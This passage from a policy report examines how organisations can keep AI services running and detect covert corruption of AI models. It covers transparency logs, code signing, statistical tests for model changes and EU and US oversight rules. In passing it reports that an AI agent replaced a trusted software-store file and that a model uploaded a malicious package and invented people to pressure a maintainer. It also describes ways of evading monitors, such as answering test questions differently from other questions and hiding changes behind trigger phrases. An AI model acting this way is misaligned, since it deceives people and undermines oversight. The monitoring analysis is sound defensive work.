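Small organisations would pay the most for each question. A clinic whose staff ask 50,000 questions a year would pay its first provider £1,000, but if set-up and checks cost as much as they do for the hospital, a standby provider would cost £26,000. Shelby's answer is to base the rules on what would happen if the AI failed. He sorts AI systems by how important they are and whether the organisation could replace them, manage with a simpler method or do neither. A company with enough call-centre staff can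 manage without its customer-service chatbot. A bank that has scrapped its old software for spotting suspicious payments may have no alternative to its new AI model, so it should get the most attention.

A law could require a working fallback and let each organisation decide whether that should be a second model, older software or trained staff. Inspectors would have to see the fallback in use. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* describes similar advice from the European Central Bank, which wants financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. Shelby points out that human oversight protects a service only if the organisation still employs people who can do the work without AI and gives them regular practice.

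Redundancy also makes systems more complicated, and the extra parts can fail. Amazon's 2025 outage began when two of its three redundant enactors interfered with each other. Running on several clouds at once is at least practical. Form3, a payments company, does it and says it designed its system this way to keep payments moving. But payment technology is Form3's whole business, and a hospital would probably have fewer engineers to maintain such a system.

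Adding a second provider also adds another place where data can leak. If each provider has a 1% chance a year of exposing patients' records, and the risks are independent, using two raises the hospital's annual chance of at least one leak to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending the second provider no records until it needs to switch, or by removing patients' names from the questions it compares.

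A customer could also satisfy a rule that only counted suppliers by buying from two AI companies that rent from the same cloud, and would still depend on that cloud. Regulators could instead require customers to find out which clouds, web indexes and base models their suppliers use, and to choose a second supplier that does not share the most important ones. Customers would need their suppliers' co-operation to do this.

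Even a well-chosen backup may fail if everyone needs it at the same time. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the seven assistants that Similarweb tracks, and Gemini had 24.7%. If ChatGPT went down and all its users moved to Gemini, Gemini's traffic would rise to (56.6 + 24.7) / 24.7 ≈ 3.3 times normal. A hospital that tested switching to its backup when demand was normal would not discover this problem. It could pay for reserved capacity, but only a regulator with information from many customers could tell whether a provider had promised the same capacity to all of them.

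## Can monitoring catch quiet corruption?

Stored text is easy to monitor reliably if someone kept a record of the earlier version, but an AI model's answers are much harder to monitor because there is no single correct version to compare them with.

### Transparency logs

SHA-256, the most common way to compute a hash, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to write a false methotrexate page with the same hash as the true one.

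Readers still need a trustworthy place to find the right hash. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets outsiders check whether anyone has changed or removed an entry. Suppose the MHRA logged every edition of its pages, and the log had four entries, A, B, C and D:

1. The log's software computes a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
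3. It joins those two hashes and hashes them again, which gives a single "root" hash for the whole log.
4. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

To check that C is in the log, a reader's software needs only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. It can use these to recompute the root and compare the result with the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to this tree of hashes, so checking one entry among *N* takes about log₂ *N* hashes. For a billion entries, 30 hashes are enough, and they take up less than a kilobyte. Another short proof confirms that a new root still covers every entry behind an older root.

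The log also needs independent monitors. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show one reader a root that nobody else sees. To prevent this, some logs have outside organisations, called witnesses, sign each root before readers' software accepts it. Monitors also have to read the entries. If an intruder published "daily" through the MHRA's own account, the log would record it as a valid new edition, and a pharmacist would have to notice the change.

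### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of transparency logs followed a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, while Gmail seemed to work normally. DigiNotar found the intrusion in July and cancelled some of the certificates but did not warn the public. The Google certificate remained in use until late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had its own list of the companies that issued Google's certificates.

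Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates from public issuers unless log operators have signed promises to include them. An intruder at an issuer can still create a false certificate for gov.uk, but Chrome will normally reject it unless it goes into logs that the British government can search.

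Logging a certificate publicly does not guarantee that the owner of the address it covers will see it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian company issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public address-lookup service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after other people had pointed them out. Its alerts had not covered certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

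### Signed software, models and photographs

Software developers can sign their files with a secret key, and users can check the signature with a matching public key. Many developers found that keeping secret keys safe for years was hard. Sigstore, a free service, instead lets them log in with an existing account, gives them a certificate that lasts ten minutes, and records the signature in a transparency log. Developers can sign an AI model in the same way, by hashing all its files and signing the list of hashes.

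Signatures would have helped with only some of the 2026 incidents. When an agent replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's software store, any program that checked the original publisher's signature would have rejected the new file. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was the model's own, so a signature would only have identified the account that uploaded it.

A trusted developer can also sign malicious code. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program used in most versions of Linux, published two releases with a hidden backdoor. The maintainer had contributed for more than two years and signed both releases properly. Accounts that were probably fake had earlier pressed the program's original maintainer to share control, much as Mythos 5 later used invented people to press a maintainer to accept its code. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor because logins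 were taking about half a second longer than usual.

For photographs and video, the main standard is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It attaches a signed record to a file, showing which camera or software made it and any later edits. Many websites strip this record from uploaded pictures, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. A valid record can also mislead. In September 2025, Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued for one camera after a user got the camera to sign a picture taken with a different one.

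All these methods can show that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that its contents are true. If an MHRA editor typed the wrong dose and signed the page, the page would still pass every check.

### Detecting that a model has changed

An assistant can word its answer differently each time, so hashes of its answers may differ from one day to the next even if nobody has changed the model. A provider could publish hashes of its model and system prompt instead, but users could not tell whether its servers were running those files. Apple's Private Cloud Compute service solves part of this problem. Its servers use special hardware to prove which software they are running, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software is in a public log. This makes it hard to swap the software secretly, but it does not establish that a model is free of bias.

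Most providers offer no such proof, so researchers have looked for signs of change in the output. Some services report the probability a model gave to each token. These numbers vary slightly from run to run, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that simple statistics can separate this noise from real changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It also reports that third parties do little to monitor most paid model services because earlier tests cost too much.

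When a service returns only text, a tester can look for questions on which the model is almost exactly torn between two words. If the first word's score exceeds the second's by *d*, and these are the only two candidates, the model picks the first with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. When the scores are tied, the model picks each word half the time. If a small change to the model raises *d* from 0 to 0.02, P rises to only 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at 0.01, which a tester can see in a few dozen answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs with tied scores, called "border inputs", and reports accuracy similar to that of methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only test.

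*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes similar methods for checking whether a company that resells access to a model is supplying that model. A dishonest company might recognise strange test questions and send only those to the genuine model. To avoid this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses questions like the ones ordinary users ask, and asks each only once. But its method is for open-weight models, which testers can run themselves for comparison. Testers could not make this comparison for ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of its model.

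These tests can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Providers often update their models for good reasons, so most alarms would come from harmless changes. The tests would also miss a model that was biased from the start.

### How many answers a test needs

To find out what a change does to answers, outsiders can put the same questions to an assistant in every period and compare the results. Suppose they ask which of two policies is better, and the assistant favours policy A in a share *p*₁ of answers one week and *p*₂ the next. The number of answers needed in each week is approximately:

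*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. These are the usual error rates in such research. For a shift from 50% to 51%, the sum is 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 answers. The costs below assume two pence per answer, as in the earlier hospital example:

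| Shift in answers favouring policy A | Answers needed per period | Cost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | About 39,000 | £780 |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 | £196 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,600 | £32 |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 | £8 |

A university or newspaper could afford any of these tests for one subject. But monitoring 100 subjects would produce about five false alarms per period on average. To cut that to one every 20 periods and still detect a one-point shift, the monitor would need about 93,000 answers per subject, which would cost £186,000 for all 100.

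Nobody could read that many answers, so software would have to classify each one by the policy it favoured. If it misclassified 10% of them at random, a real one-point shift would look like 0.8 points, and the number of answers needed to detect it would rise from 39,000 to about 61,000.

A monitor that can detect only five-point shifts may still be useful. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of hidden arguments had little effect on opinion, so a one-point change in an assistant's answers would probably have even less.

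Tests of plain facts need far fewer questions, because the tester knows the right answer. If an intruder made an assistant give wrong doses for 5% of medicines, a random sample of 59 medicines would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. A health agency could run that test every hour.

### Changes that a test can miss

A change that depends on who is asking can cancel out in the average. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view. Suppose an assistant normally favours basic income in half its answers, and an operator changes this to 60% for opponents and 40% for supporters. If a tester's accounts are split equally between opponents and supporters, the overall figure stays at 50%. A tester who has never expressed a view might also see no change.

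Testers can instead recruit real users, as the Princeton audit of ChatGPT did with 160 people before the US midterm elections. But if each person supplied one answer with the chatbot's memory on and one with it off, comparing the two sets would reliably detect only shifts of about 15 points or more. Asking each person more questions would help, though less than recruiting more people.

Rare changes are also hard to find. If an assistant alters its answers to a share *r* of questions, a tester needs to ask about 3/*r* random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer. If one answer in 10,000 is altered, the tester needs about 30,000 questions and must then recognise the altered answer as wrong. If the change appears only after a phrase the attacker chose, random questions will almost certainly never trigger it.

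A monitor that collected 5,600 answers a day would usually need a week to detect a one-point shift, but only about seven hours to detect a five-point one. If someone altered an assistant a few days before an election, the monitor might not detect a small shift until after people had voted.

### Who does the monitoring?

A monitor should not depend on the system it is checking. A monitor that uses a similar model may make the same mistakes, and one that runs on the same cloud account may fail in the same outage. An intruder who takes over that account can also alter the monitor's records.

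Providers can see more of their own systems than anyone else, and their checks can catch mistakes, intruders and some dishonest employees. These checks offer little protection against an owner who orders a change, because the owner can also order staff to ignore what the checks find. Outsiders see less, but the owner does not control what they publish.

### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

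Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives deadlines for the first report:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
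| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

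The deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved, so they do little to reveal corruption that nobody has noticed. If a patient died after an assistant gave the wrong methotrexate dose, the provider would have ten days to report the death after linking it to the assistant. A slant in political answers might not count as a serious incident unless it broke a law that protects fundamental rights or began with a serious breach.

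Lawyers disagree about what the EU AI Act requires even in a conspicuous case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face intrusion.

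The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

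The code's rules for "Model Reports", which companies send to the AI Office when they release a model, come closer to covering hidden changes. The reports must include the system prompt. Companies must also assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes influencing large populations in ways people cannot reasonably detect. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must update the report before releasing the change.

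A company following the code would have to tell the AI Office if it added a large hidden persuasion campaign. But the office would still depend on the company's account. An employee who bypassed internal review, as happened at xAI, would presumably not file an update either. The public may see only a summary of the report, and the code does not require the summary to include the system prompt.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

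The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, calls it the first chatbot with this status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and must assess risks including effects on elections and public security.

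ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Many conversations don't involve a web search, so it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating plain chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

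The law requires independent audits at least once a year. An auditor who examined how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources might find a lasting bias, but could easily miss one that someone switched on for a week. Access to data may help more. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks to society, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm news publishers. Private conversations are not publicly accessible, so researchers looking for personalised changes would probably need OpenAI's internal data.

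### The White House accord

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

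The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Mascellino's account of the accord lists hacking and biological and chemical threats as risks to monitor, but not manipulation or altered answers. The controls must also cover "alignment", so an auditor could reasonably look for a hidden political loyalty, though the accord does not clearly require it.

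Each company also chooses its own auditor. The EU code is stricter about independence, since it excludes outside evaluators who depend financially on the company they test.

None of these rules requires anyone to test an assistant's answers continuously from outside. The closest is the code's requirement that companies give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. The code also bars companies from training on the test questions without permission and from retaliating against evaluators who follow its conditions. But a company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for up to 30 business days (six weeks), so an evaluator who found a political slant a month before an election might have to wait until after the vote to publish.
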